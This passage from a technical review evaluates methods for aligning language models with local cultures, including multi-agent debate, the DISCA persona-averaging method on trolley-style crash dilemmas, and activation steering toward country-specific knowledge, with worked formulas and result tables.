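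Debate also offers no protection when both models make the same mistake, because an answer they agree on becomes final without going to the judge. Across all 21 pairs, the share of stories on which both debaters were wrong rose from 14.5 percent before the exchange to 17.5 percent after it. Debate resolved many more disagreements correctly than incorrectly, but most of the remaining wrong verdicts were on stories where both debaters were wrong after the exchange.

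The risk would probably be greater without the rule. In Singh and colleagues' country-only test, the seven models correctly labelled 86 percent of acceptable actions on average but only 66 percent of violations, and they shared a tendency to miss violations. If two models both treat an empty plate as a compliment, both would label Michael polite, and the Egyptian custom would not come up in the debate.

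One possible remedy is to make the debaters represent different cultures. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, using three models to answer open questions about food, festivals and manners in English and Chinese. A panel of model judges with different cultural personas voted on whether each answer favoured a particular culture. In all six combinations of model and language, ordinary debate reduced the share of answers that the panel considered unbiased. For GPT-4o in English, the share fell from 69 to 59 percent. Debate between Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian personas raised the share in all six combinations, to 86 percent for GPT-4o in English.

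This supports the worry that debaters without distinct perspectives reinforce a shared default, although Tan and colleagues ran each test only once. It is weaker evidence that personas produce better local advice. Tan and colleagues instructed the personas to seek common ground and turn culture-specific details into general principles, which favours neutral answers. A neutral answer about table manners could score well with the panel even if it didn't mention that Michael should leave some food on his plate.

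## Averaging a panel of national personas

DISCA, from Dao-Sy and colleagues, also uses several personas but averages their answer scores instead of having them debate. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, also tests the parts of the method separately, and the results suggest that DISCA works for different reasons than its design implies.

### Crash dilemmas as the yardstick

The main test is MultiTP, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can spare only one of two groups. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate.

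Most of the dilemmas contrast the groups on one of six attributes. A model's preference on an attribute is how often it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, or people of high status over people of low status. The model's misalignment with a country is

misalignment = √(Σ (model's share − country's share)²),

where the sum runs over the six attributes. It ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an error of about 25 percentage points on every attribute.

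This measure penalizes a model for being too certain. If a country's respondents spare the young 75 percent of the time, a model that always spares the young is off by 25 points, the same as a model that chooses at random. Of the 19 models that Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-4o Mini matched people worst, mainly because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing.

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) notes that the Moral Machine's respondents were disproportionately young and male, so the country targets drawn from this human data do not represent whole populations.

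Dao-Sy and colleagues use 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries, written in that country's language. They average the model's probabilities instead of counting its choices, so the score depends directly on how confident the model is.

### From four personas to one answer

The personas come from the latest completed wave of the WVS. For each country, the software averages answers on ten measures, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, for each of three age groups (under 36, 36 to 55, and over 55) and for the whole population. It then turns each average into one of four set phrases. The young American persona, for example, is "moderately religious" and "rather happy". The four resulting personas can be very similar. Apart from age, the American ones differ only in national pride and in how strongly they oppose contested moral acts.

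For each dilemma, the model answers once without a persona and once under each of the four. It then repeats all five answers with the options swapped, to cancel any preference for the letter A or B. DISCA works with the gap between the two options' scores, after scaling it by a fixed amount for each attribute. At the end it converts the final gap into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / 0.5)).

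Suppose the model must choose between sparing a boy and sparing an elderly man. Without a persona, the gap is 1.0 in the boy's favour, so the model spares him with a probability of 88 percent. Under the four personas, the gaps are 0.45, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55. Their average, the consensus, is 0.5, which would lower the probability to 73 percent.

How far the model should move towards the consensus depends on how reliable the personas are. Dao-Sy and colleagues derive the ideal share of the move, often called a shrinkage factor:

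γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N).

This value of γ minimises the expected squared error, where Δ is the true difference between the population's gap and the model's own, τ² is the variance of the personas' errors, and N is the number of personas.

If the true difference in the example is 0.5, the model should adopt the consensus almost completely, because the four personas nearly agree. Their variance is about 0.0017, so γ is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0004), or more than 0.99. With the same true difference but persona gaps of −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5, the consensus is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.83 and γ falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.21), or about 0.55. The model should then move only from 1.0 to 0.73, which leaves the boy with a probability of 81 percent.

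DISCA cannot apply this formula directly, because Δ depends on the human answers that DISCA is meant to predict. The formula also assumes that the personas' errors are independent and cancel out on average. If all four personas share the same stereotype, they will agree, and γ will be close to 1 even though the consensus is wrong.

A spread between personas may reflect the model's exaggerated picture of social groups rather than real disagreement in the country. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 personas from seven social and demographic categories, and found that the personas changed the models' crash decisions more than the same traits changed people's. Politics had the strongest effect. The distance between GPT-4o's decisions under its two political personas was 0.48, and a progressive persona reversed the model's preference on social status. DISCA's survey-based descriptions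 are less crude than a single political label, but Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the personas move the model in the right direction and have not tested this assumption.

### The refinement, the gate and the running average

DISCA next looks for small improvements on the consensus. It draws 64 random shifts and checks whether each would bring the answer closer to each persona's than the model's plain answer was. With g as the gain in closeness, in units of the typical size of the shifts, the value of a shift to a persona is

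v(g) = g^0.88 if g is positive, and −2.25 × |g|^0.88 if it is negative.

A loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. This figure comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on how people weigh gains and losses. The consensus gets 70 percent of the weight in the total value, and the personas share the rest. The refinement is an average of the 64 shifts, weighted heavily toward those with higher total value.

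Random draws can mislead, so DISCA does this twice with fresh draws and compares the results. It multiplies the average of the two refinements by

r = exp(−(difference between the runs)² / 0.04).

If the runs differ by 0.05, r is 0.94 and most of the refinement is kept. If they differ by 0.2, r falls to 0.37. Dao-Sy and colleagues call this a reliability gate.

The gate is a poor substitute for the shrinkage formula because it limits only the refinement, while the formula would limit the whole move towards the consensus when the personas disagree. Another step mixes the consensus with the model's plain answer, according to how evenly the weights are spread over the random shifts. The consensus typically gets about 65 to 70 percent of the weight. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models with complete records, it tended to get more weight when the personas disagreed, though the formula would give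 it less.

In the example with the four similar personas, a 65 percent weight on the consensus gives a gap of 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.0, or about 0.68. A typical refinement would change the gap by less than 0.01.

Finally, DISCA blends the result with a running average of its earlier answers for the same country:

final gap = *a* × running average + (1 − *a*) × gap for this dilemma.

The weight *a* is 0 for the first 50 dilemmas and then 1 − exp(−(t − 50)/100), where t is the number of dilemmas already processed. After 150 dilemmas, *a* is 0.63. If the running average is 0.3 at that point, the gap for the boy falls from 0.68 to 0.44, and his probability of being spared falls from 80 to 71 percent. By the last dilemma, *a* is 0.93. Over all 310 dilemmas, the running average gets slightly more than half of the total weight.

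The running average combines all six attributes, so late in the run, the choice between the boy and the elderly man depends mostly on earlier answers, including those about pets, athletes and executives. This is a strange way to represent a country's values, but it prevents extreme answers.

### The main results

DISCA reduced average misalignment on all seven models that Dao-Sy and colleagues tested:

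| Model | Plain model | DISCA | Reduction | Countries improved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .849 | .668 | 21.4% | 20 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | .403 | .350 | 13.1% | 16 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | .454 | .346 | 23.7% | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .575 | .466 | 18.9% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .453 | .362 | 20.1% | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | .638 | .571 | 10.4% | 17 |
| Gemma-4-E2B (2B) | .495 | .478 | 3.4% | 14 |

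A lower score does not always mean that the model's priorities match the country's. With DISCA, the correlation between the model's six preferences and the human ones was still about zero for Llama and was −0.35 for Phi-3.5-mini. Llama's main problem was the number of lives. Its error on this attribute fell from 59 to 45 percentage points, but in every country it still spared the larger group less often than people did.

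On Phi-4, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared DISCA with other training-free methods:

| Method | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| DISCA | .346 |
| Average over six demographic personas, without survey data | .364 |
| Dropout (random parts of the model switched off) | .403 |
| Activation steering | .430 |
| Fixed shift in the answer scores for each country | .439 |
| Written WVS profile of the country | .452 |
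| Plain model | .454 |

Putting the country's survey profile in a single prompt barely helped, and two other country prompts scored .455 and .459. DISCA can therefore help on a task where simple prompting fails. The comparison with activation steering is less informative because the test added only one vector per country, at one layer and one strength. Dao-Sy and colleagues say a more thorough search might have produced better results.

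The persona average in the second row achieved 83 percent of DISCA's improvement without any survey data. But with one-sentence persona descriptions instead of long ones, the same method scored .460, slightly worse than the plain model.

Phi-4 improved most for the United States, where misalignment fell from .497 to .243, although the method is intended to help countries far from the default. For Iran, misalignment rose from .397 to .530.

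### Which parts do the work

A later analysis by Dao-Sy and colleagues does not support their claim in the May 2026 preprint that the main steering signal is disagreement within a country rather than consensus. They had recorded the intermediate values for every dilemma, so they could switch off parts of the method and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

| Model | Plain model | Consensus only | Consensus and running average | Full DISCA | Full DISCA without running average |
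|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .849 | .794 | .643 | .668 | .830 |
| Magistral-Small | .403 | .330 | .350 | .350 | .302 |
| Phi-4 | .454 | .378 | .344 | .346 | .359 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .575 | .564 | .465 | .466 | .549 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .453 | .373 | .338 | .362 | .389 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | .638 | .649 | .562 | .571 | .668 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | .495 | .508 | .480 | .478 | .498 |

The persona consensus and the running average account for most of the improvement, but their relative importance varies a lot by model. Consensus alone produced most of the gain on Phi-4 but under a third of it on Llama, and it made the two smallest models worse. The running average helped every model except Magistral, which had its best result without it.

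The refinement did not help on this measure, since removing it slightly lowered misalignment on all seven models, by at most .0042. The gate reduced the refinement more when the personas disagreed, as intended, and switching it off made the scores slightly worse. But the gate mostly limited the harm from a step the method did not need. On the two models with complete records, the refinement was typically only 1.0 and 0.5 percent as large as the consensus gap.

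On those two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, full DISCA scored .3563 and .3950, better than combining the same answers more simply by averaging the personas' probabilities, averaging their gaps or taking a majority vote. However, none of these simpler methods had the running average. When Dao-Sy and colleagues added it to the simple average of the gaps, that method scored .3530 and .3903, slightly better than full DISCA.

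Disagreement between personas was also a poor predictor of the size of the plain model's error, with a correlation of 0.06 on one model and 0.02 on the other. All four personas favoured the same side in about nine out of ten dilemmas, so there was little disagreement to use.

These results are a good reason to prefer the simple version, which averages the personas' score gaps and leaves out the random shifts, the value function and the gate.

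### How much of the gain is cultural?

Dao-Sy and colleagues ran DISCA for each country with another country's personas. If DISCA worked by representing Vietnam's values, for example, it should do much worse for Vietnam with personas built from German survey answers.

| Personas | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The right country's | .3561 | .3949 |
| A random other country's | .3571 | .4124 |
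| The most distant country's | .3589 | .4162 |

On the smaller model, even the most distant country's personas kept about 97 percent of the improvement over a plain run, which scored .449. On the larger model, where the plain run scored .468, they kept about 71 percent. A country's own personas did better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries.

The result for the larger model also depends on the baseline. Dao-Sy and colleagues computed a second plain run together with the persona answers, and in that run Qwen2.5-14B scored .403. DISCA's advantage over this baseline was only .008, and DISCA with the wrong personas did worse than the plain model.

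Another check compared DISCA's answers for each country with the human preferences of randomly assigned countries. The answers fitted the right countries no better than the random ones, and the same was true of the plain models. Part of the reason may be that people's crash preferences are fairly similar across these countries, which would make a cultural improvement hard to detect.

Most of the gain on these two models therefore seems to have little to do with the particular country. A likelier explanation is that personas and running averages make a model less confident, which improves its MultiTP score. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested how much lower confidence alone could achieve by dividing the plain model's gaps by a constant, without using personas or country information. Dividing by 8 gave lower misalignment than full DISCA on four of the seven models. On Phi-4, it brought misalignment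 to .381, achieving about two thirds of DISCA's improvement.

They chose the constant 8 using the human answers, so the comparison is not fair, but it does show how much a model can gain on this test without any cultural knowledge. They also tried no divisor above 8, so it remains unclear how well a coin toss would score.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, found a similar effect without using human answers to set the adjustment. They applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections a model uses to relate words to each other. At a dropout rate of 10 percent, 24 of 32 models moved closer to the overall Moral Machine preferences. The test used nine attributes and did not distinguish between countries. They caution that a better score does not guarantee better alignment, and the match could get worse on individual attributes such as age and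 species.

DISCA may still add something cultural on other models. On Phi-4 it clearly beat both dropout and the best constant, but Dao-Sy and colleagues did not test the wrong personas there. They also did not apply the running average to the plain model's answers, a comparison that would show how much of the improvement requires personas.

### Beyond crash dilemmas

The persona panel also helped on NormAd, the etiquette test, when the prompt named only the country. On 622 stories from 17 countries, DISCA raised accuracy from 55.4 to 57.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.0 to 55.4 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. This version of DISCA had no running average. Simply averaging the personas did almost as well.

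Stating the relevant rule in the prompt helped far more. The plain 7B model scored 74.8 percent with the rule, and adding DISCA lowered the score to 70.8 percent. A developer who has the local rule would do better to use it without the panel. The drop makes sense, since a persona's general religiosity or national pride adds nothing useful to an instruction to leave some food on the plate.

The results on GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of international survey questions, depended on the setup. Dao-Sy and colleagues first used 969 questions that had two options, or four that they merged into two. On Qwen2.5-7B, DISCA reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from .367 to .319, while averaging the personas' probabilities reduced it only to .359. But only DISCA had the running average, which here combined answers to unrelated survey questions. Such an average probably contains little information about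 a country's opinion on the next question, so DISCA's advantage may again come mostly from less extreme answers.

The second setup kept all the answer options and dropped the running average. It also excluded WVS questions, because the personas were based on WVS data.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | .613 | .669 |
| Written WVS profile | .593 | .613 |
| DISCA | .584 | .611 |
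| Average of the personas' probabilities | .569 | .588 |

DISCA still improved on the plain models, but the simple average did better, which is unsurprising when the target is a distribution of opinions.

For free text, the model writes five passages, one without a persona and one under each of the four personas, and DISCA picks one. The MAKIEval test counts how many things typical of the target country appear in the passage. Across 288 requests that named no country, DISCA raised Qwen2.5-7B's total from 8 to 47. Choosing by a simple average of the personas' scores instead gave 49. An AI judge preferred DISCA's passage for cultural fit in 117 of 124 pairs, excluding ties.

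These gains are less impressive than they look, because the plain model could not know which country to write about and almost any method that told it would have helped. When the request named the country, the plain model's passages contained 245 typical things and DISCA's only 189. Naming the country is simpler than using DISCA and apparently works much better here.

Naming the country also gave the best results on two other benchmarks, both tested on Qwen2.5-7B without the running average. On MENAValues, which uses opinion surveys from the Middle East and North Africa, the distance from the human answers was .660 for the plain model, .642 when the prompt named the country and .662 with DISCA. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that DISCA did poorly partly because seven of the 14 countries had no WVS data, so their personas came from a regional average. That cannot be the whole explanation, because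 DISCA also did slightly worse than the plain model in the seven countries with data.

On CDEval, which measures Hofstede's cultural dimensions, naming the country gave a rank correlation of .268 with the published country scores, while DISCA gave .127. The published scores are a doubtful target, but both methods were compared against them.

### One question at a time

The running average makes DISCA hard to use in a chatbot. On MultiTP, the method processes 310 similar dilemmas for one country in a row. A chatbot might get a question from Hanoi about contradicting a manager, then one from Lima about a wedding gift. Each country would need its own running average, and the first 50 questions would not benefit from it. After that, the answer to an employee in Hanoi could depend on what other Vietnamese users had asked and in what order.

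Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest estimating the average once from a separate set of questions for each country, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, the scores without a running average are the better guide to performance on single questions. Without the running average, full DISCA improved five of the seven models. The gain was large for Phi-4 and Magistral but only about 2 percent for Llama, and Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma got slightly worse.

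Speed is less of an obstacle because the software can process DISCA's ten prompts per question in batches. On Phi-4, DISCA took about 3.6 times as long as the plain model. It often doesn't need to run on every question. In a larger NormAd test, using it only on the quarter of questions where the plain model was least certain preserved 93 percent of the improvement in macro-F1, which weights the three possible answers equally.

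Averaging does not guarantee that every group in the panel benefits, because the loss-averse step discourages changes that hurt one persona but does not forbid them. Dao-Sy and colleagues advise against using DISCA for consequential decisions about individuals and recommend following a user's own stated preferences when available.

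## Steering hidden states towards local knowledge

Activation steering acts earlier than DISCA, by changing the hidden states that produce the answer scores. Dao-Sy and colleagues included it only as a brief comparison. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested it more thoroughly on questions about local life.

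Veselovsky and colleagues open with the example of a pumpkin's colour. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese speakers often answer "green" even when speaking English. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question specified pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local knowledge but didn't use it when the language of the question was the only cue.

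### The explicit–implicit localization gap

An explicit prompt names the country, while an implicit prompt leaves the model to infer it from the language. The explicit–implicit localization gap is the difference in how often the model gives the local answer. For Turkey, it is

gap = P(local answer | English question with "I live in Turkey") − P(local answer | same question in Turkish, no country).

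Veselovsky and colleagues measured the gap on 11,974 questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question had two options, and the questions came from four sets:

- **Cities:** where the user most likely lives, for example Chicago or Istanbul.
- **Names:** which name is most likely the user's, for example Bill or Sergey.
- **Customs:** questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".
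- **CulturalBench:** questions from an existing benchmark, with the country names removed.

*CulturalBench* (2024) contains 1,696 questions on 17 topics, each checked by five annotators and kept only if a majority agreed. The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.4 percent. Veselovsky and colleagues used an easier version that paired each correct answer with one wrong answer at a time.

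The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B but 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B but 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali.

Not all of this gap reflects hidden cultural knowledge. The formula changes both the prompt's language and whether it names the country, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will also have a large gap. Comparing Bengali prompts with and without the country would isolate the effect of naming it. Refusals can also affect the gap. Without a country, GPT-4o gave no usable answer to 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions, mostly because it declined to guess. It is reasonable not to guess where a stranger lives, but counting these refusals as failures would widen the gap.

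Naming the United States improved the answers to English questions too, so the models don't seem to simply assume that everyone is American. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the models treat English as a universal language, so that an English question is weak evidence of where the user lives.

Putting a single word such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" before a question shrank the gap sharply for every model and language, and often closed most of it. Real conversations often contain such words, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use than on the benchmark.

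### Finding the layers that matter

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find where Gemma 2 9B adapts its answer to a country. Activation patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes.

Suppose an English prompt asks for a common name "here" and offers (1) George and (2) Sergey. The model answers 1. A Russian translation of the prompt labels the same options A and B, and the model answers B. The researchers take the hidden state of the last token in the Russian run, after a given layer, and put it in the same place in the English run. The answer then depends on the layer:

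- **Early layers:** the answer is still 1, because the later layers read the English prompt again and overwrite what was copied.
- **Late layers:** the answer is B, because the copied state already contains the finished reply.
- **Middle layers:** the answer is 2. The preference for Sergey has carried over, but the English prompt still determines the label.

The probability of the third outcome rose sharply at layer 23 and dropped at layer 30. The same pattern was stronger when both prompts were in the local language and only one named the country. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses one mechanism for both kinds of cue.

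The evidence for a specifically cultural mechanism is weaker. If both prompts list their options in the same order, the copied state may encode only the answer's position, such as "second option", which any multiple-choice question could produce. Running the same test on arithmetic or geography questions would show whether the pattern is specific to culture. Steering provides better evidence because it uses an average over many questions, so it cannot depend on the position of any one answer.

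### Computing and adding a vector

The steering vector is a difference of means. The researchers run the model on many questions that name the country and on the same questions without it, and record the last token's hidden state at one layer. Then

*v* = (average hidden state with the country) − (average hidden state without it).

As the model runs, they add *v* to its hidden state, multiplied by the strength *α*.

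Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two questions that begin "I live in Turkey" produce the hidden states (3, 4) and (5, 2), which average (4, 3). Without that sentence, the same questions produce (2, 3) and (2, 1), which average (2, 2). The vector for Turkey is therefore (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1).

A new question asks whether the user lives in Istanbul or Chicago, without mentioning Turkey. It produces the hidden state (1, 2). Suppose the rest of the model scores the two cities so that Istanbul's score minus Chicago's equals the first number minus the second.

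| Strength *α* | Hidden state | Score gap | Probability of Istanbul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 1 | 73% |

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each question and keeps what mentioning Turkey adds to all of them. In the experiments, subtracting a country's vector made answers more American.

Veselovsky and colleagues added the vector at a single layer and only to the tokens the model generated, not to those in the prompt. Steering worked from about layer 19 to layer 28, roughly the range that patching had identified. A strength of 2 was usually best.

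### How much of the gap one vector closes

The researchers built one set of vectors from English prompts and another from prompts in the local languages. They built a third from the name questions alone. These are the percentages of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Questions | No country | Vectors from English prompts | Vectors from local-language prompts | Vectors from name questions only | Country named |
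|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | 60.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| Customs | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

The best steering vectors closed about 65 percent of the gap between leaving the country out and naming it for cities, 47 percent for names, 34 percent for customs and 30 percent for CulturalBench. Steering therefore helped least on the questions that require knowledge of local life. The city questions require little more than connecting a language with a country, such as recognising that a Turkish speaker probably lives in Istanbul.

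Veselovsky and colleagues chose the layer and strength that scored best for each country, which probably inflates the results a little. The vectors from name questions are the best check on this, because they were built and tuned using only names. They still raised scores by 24 points on cities and 8 on customs, though by less than 2 on CulturalBench. The vectors must therefore have captured something more general than a preference for local names.

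Adding vectors built from English prompts also made answers in other languages more local. For Russia, these vectors scored 77.6 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for those built from Russian prompts.

To use any of these vectors, a developer has to know the user's country, and stating the country in the prompt works better. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore also tested a "universal" vector that can be used without knowing the country. It is the average of the other countries' vectors and is meant to make the model follow whatever culture the prompt's language suggests. With two options per question, it raised scores for all five countries by 4 to 14 points.

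However, most of the two-option questions set a local answer against an American one, so a vector could score well by steering away from American answers. A result in the paper's appendix supports this suspicion. For the United States, the universal vector worked best when subtracted, at a strength of −2.

They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country. If a vector only ruled out the American answer, the model would choose at random among the other four and be correct 25 percent of the time.

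| Country | No country in prompt | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

For Bangladesh, Russia and Turkey, both vectors did much better than avoiding American answers would. This time the universal vector also worked for the United States without reversing its sign. France was the exception, since even its own vector left the model not far above chance. On average, a country's own vector closed about 43 percent of the gap and the universal vector about 27 percent.

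The vectors can also be geographically imprecise. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and the vector for Turkey produced the Levantine dabke. When they asked for a local recipe, the Russian vector produced Ukrainian borscht. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a vector may steer a model to the right part of the world more reliably than to the right country.

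### Variety and stereotypes in longer texts

If naming the country beats steering on every set of questions, steering needs another advantage to be worth using. Veselovsky and colleagues argue that it produces more varied and less stereotyped text. They wrote 24 open-ended requests, such as a short story about a boy and his kite, and had the models answer each one 30 times. They then used a separate OpenAI model to turn each text into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. A higher score means more similar texts.

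Naming the country raised the average similarity for all five models they tested, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. They then steered Gemma 2 9B:

| Language | No country | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |
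| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |

On average, steering avoided about four fifths of the increase in similarity that came from naming the country.

GPT-4o read pairs of texts and picked the one that relied more on clichés about the culture, or declared a tie. In four of the five languages, it picked steered texts less often than texts from prompts that named the country, but in French it picked them more often. The largest difference was in English, at 15.6 against 40.3 percent. GPT-4o also judged which text was more faithful to the culture. Steering did better in every language except Turkish, with the largest lead in Bengali, at 45.6 against 18.3 percent. The error margins are mostly between 6 and 10 points, so only the English result on stereotypes and the Bengali result on faithfulness are clear-cut.

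I would not put much weight on the similarity scores. If every story about a kite mentions the Bosphorus, the stories will score as more alike even if their plots have nothing in common. Developers also want some shared local detail from localization. Many of the requests had no cultural content, including one to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old, and naming Turkey in such a request may well produce an irrelevant local reference.

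A fair comparison would also hold the degree of localization constant. Steering may keep more variety only because it changes less, in which case a weaker hint in the prompt could do the same. In the version published in 2026, Veselovsky and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between localization and diversity, and the abstract no longer claims that steering reduces stereotypes. They also recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned, which would be a much better test of faithfulness to a culture such as Bangladesh's than GPT-4o's judgment.

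In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused the same writing requests with a more elaborate vector, built using sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that break a hidden state into many features, most of which stand for a single recognisable concept. The researchers identified the features that best distinguished statements about 22 countries, then steered towards those typical of the target country.

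Two models judged the steered texts against texts from prompts that said "I am from" followed by the country. On Gemma 2 9B, the steered texts won 48 percent of the comparisons for faithfulness and lost 24 percent. For the use of less common cultural details, they won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. Adding the vector also helped when the prompt already named the country. This is decent evidence that models contain more knowledge about a culture than a prompt brings out. But prompts like "I am from Kenya" were the weakest way of naming a country in most of Wedgwood and colleagues' tests on value questions, so a better prompt might have narrowed the lead. GPT-4.1 also wrote about half of the statements used to find the features, so the method depends partly on how another model portrays each country.

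*YaPO* (2026), which trains its steering vectors instead of averaging them, reports that simple averages may be good enough for short answers but harm longer texts and widen the localization gap there. This contradicts the judgments on Gemma's stories, and the conflict will probably remain unresolved until people from the cultures concerned read the texts.

### Everyday knowledge in BLEnD

A team from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, tried a less resource-intensive kind of vector on a harder set of local facts. The facts came from *BLEnD* (2024), a benchmark of everyday knowledge that is often missing from sources such as Wikipedia. The original version covered 13 languages and 16 countries and regions, including North and South Korea.

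Native speakers wrote the benchmark's questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays, for example what time people in a region usually have dinner. At least five local people then answered each question from their own experience, without search engines or language models. A question can therefore have several acceptable answers, and these may differ from what is written in an encyclopedia.

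SemEval is a regular competition for language-processing systems. Its 2026 edition used an extended version of BLEnD that covers 33 language-culture pairs. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks. In the short-answer track, a system writes its own answer, which must match one that local people gave. In the multiple-choice track, the questions are in English and the four options come from different countries. The correct option is the one most people in the target region chose.

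These are average scores on the newly added datasets:

| System | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry in each track | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 with a simple prompt | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| DFKI (Qwen2.5-72B with steering) | no valid entry | 89.2% |

The best short-answer entry looked up regional facts and gave them to a GPT-5.2 model, but it only equalled GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Strict scoring may be part of the reason. Human raters who separately checked one team's Persian answers gave them a score 18 points higher than the automatic one. Ousidhoum and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen the original BLEnD during training, because a few entries had perfect scores for China, so they emphasise the new datasets.

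### Language vectors and their small gains

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, started from the idea that if a model stores language and culture close together, pushing it towards a language might also bring out local knowledge. They took 1,000 sentences per language from FLORES, a collection of translated texts. The language vector is

*v* = (average hidden state for sentences in the language) − (average hidden state for sentences in other languages).

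They scaled each vector to a length of 1 and added it at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B with a strength of 1. This entry came seventh of 17 in the official multiple-choice ranking, with a score of 86.96 percent.

The rank is weak evidence about steering, because a well-prompted 72B model would have done reasonably well anyway. In the team's later and more useful comparisons with the unsteered model, the vectors raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for any one locale and lowered it for others. The average change was below half a point for every configuration. The entry beat the overall winner on Egypt, 94.8 to 91.0 percent, but GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt scored 94.3 there, so that result is little evidence for the vectors.

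The best layer also varied. It was layer 2 or 3 on multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompt, and layer 7 or 8 on short answers. All of these are far from layer 26, which had looked best during development. With so many layers, locales and prompts, some small gains would appear by chance.

Random vectors of the same length, averaged over four draws, had almost no effect. The language vectors had larger effects, both good and bad, which suggests that they change something relevant but do not reliably help.

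### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is that the DFKI team had hardly any localization gap to close. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions name the country, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?", and the team's official prompt also specified the region. Veselovsky and colleagues got their gains by steering prompts that named no country, and their scores never matched those from naming one. Answering BLEnD's English questions correctly requires knowing Irish habits, and a vector cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Scores were also already around 90 percent, which left little room for improvement.

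This cannot be the whole explanation, since Khanuja and colleagues did improve on prompts that named the country. Their vectors came from statements about cultures, while the DFKI vectors came from ordinary sentences in different languages, so the content of the vectors probably matters a good deal. Veselovsky and colleagues also tried vectors based on the difference between a translated question and its English original. These raised the share of local answers by an average of about 8 points across five countries, compared with 16 for vectors based on naming the country.

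Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, offer a likely reason. They found separate groups of neurons for different cultures, mostly in the upper layers, and could change them largely independently of the neurons for language. This independence is a reason to expect language vectors to miss much of what is cultural, although Al Ghussin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that culture and language overlap inside a model.

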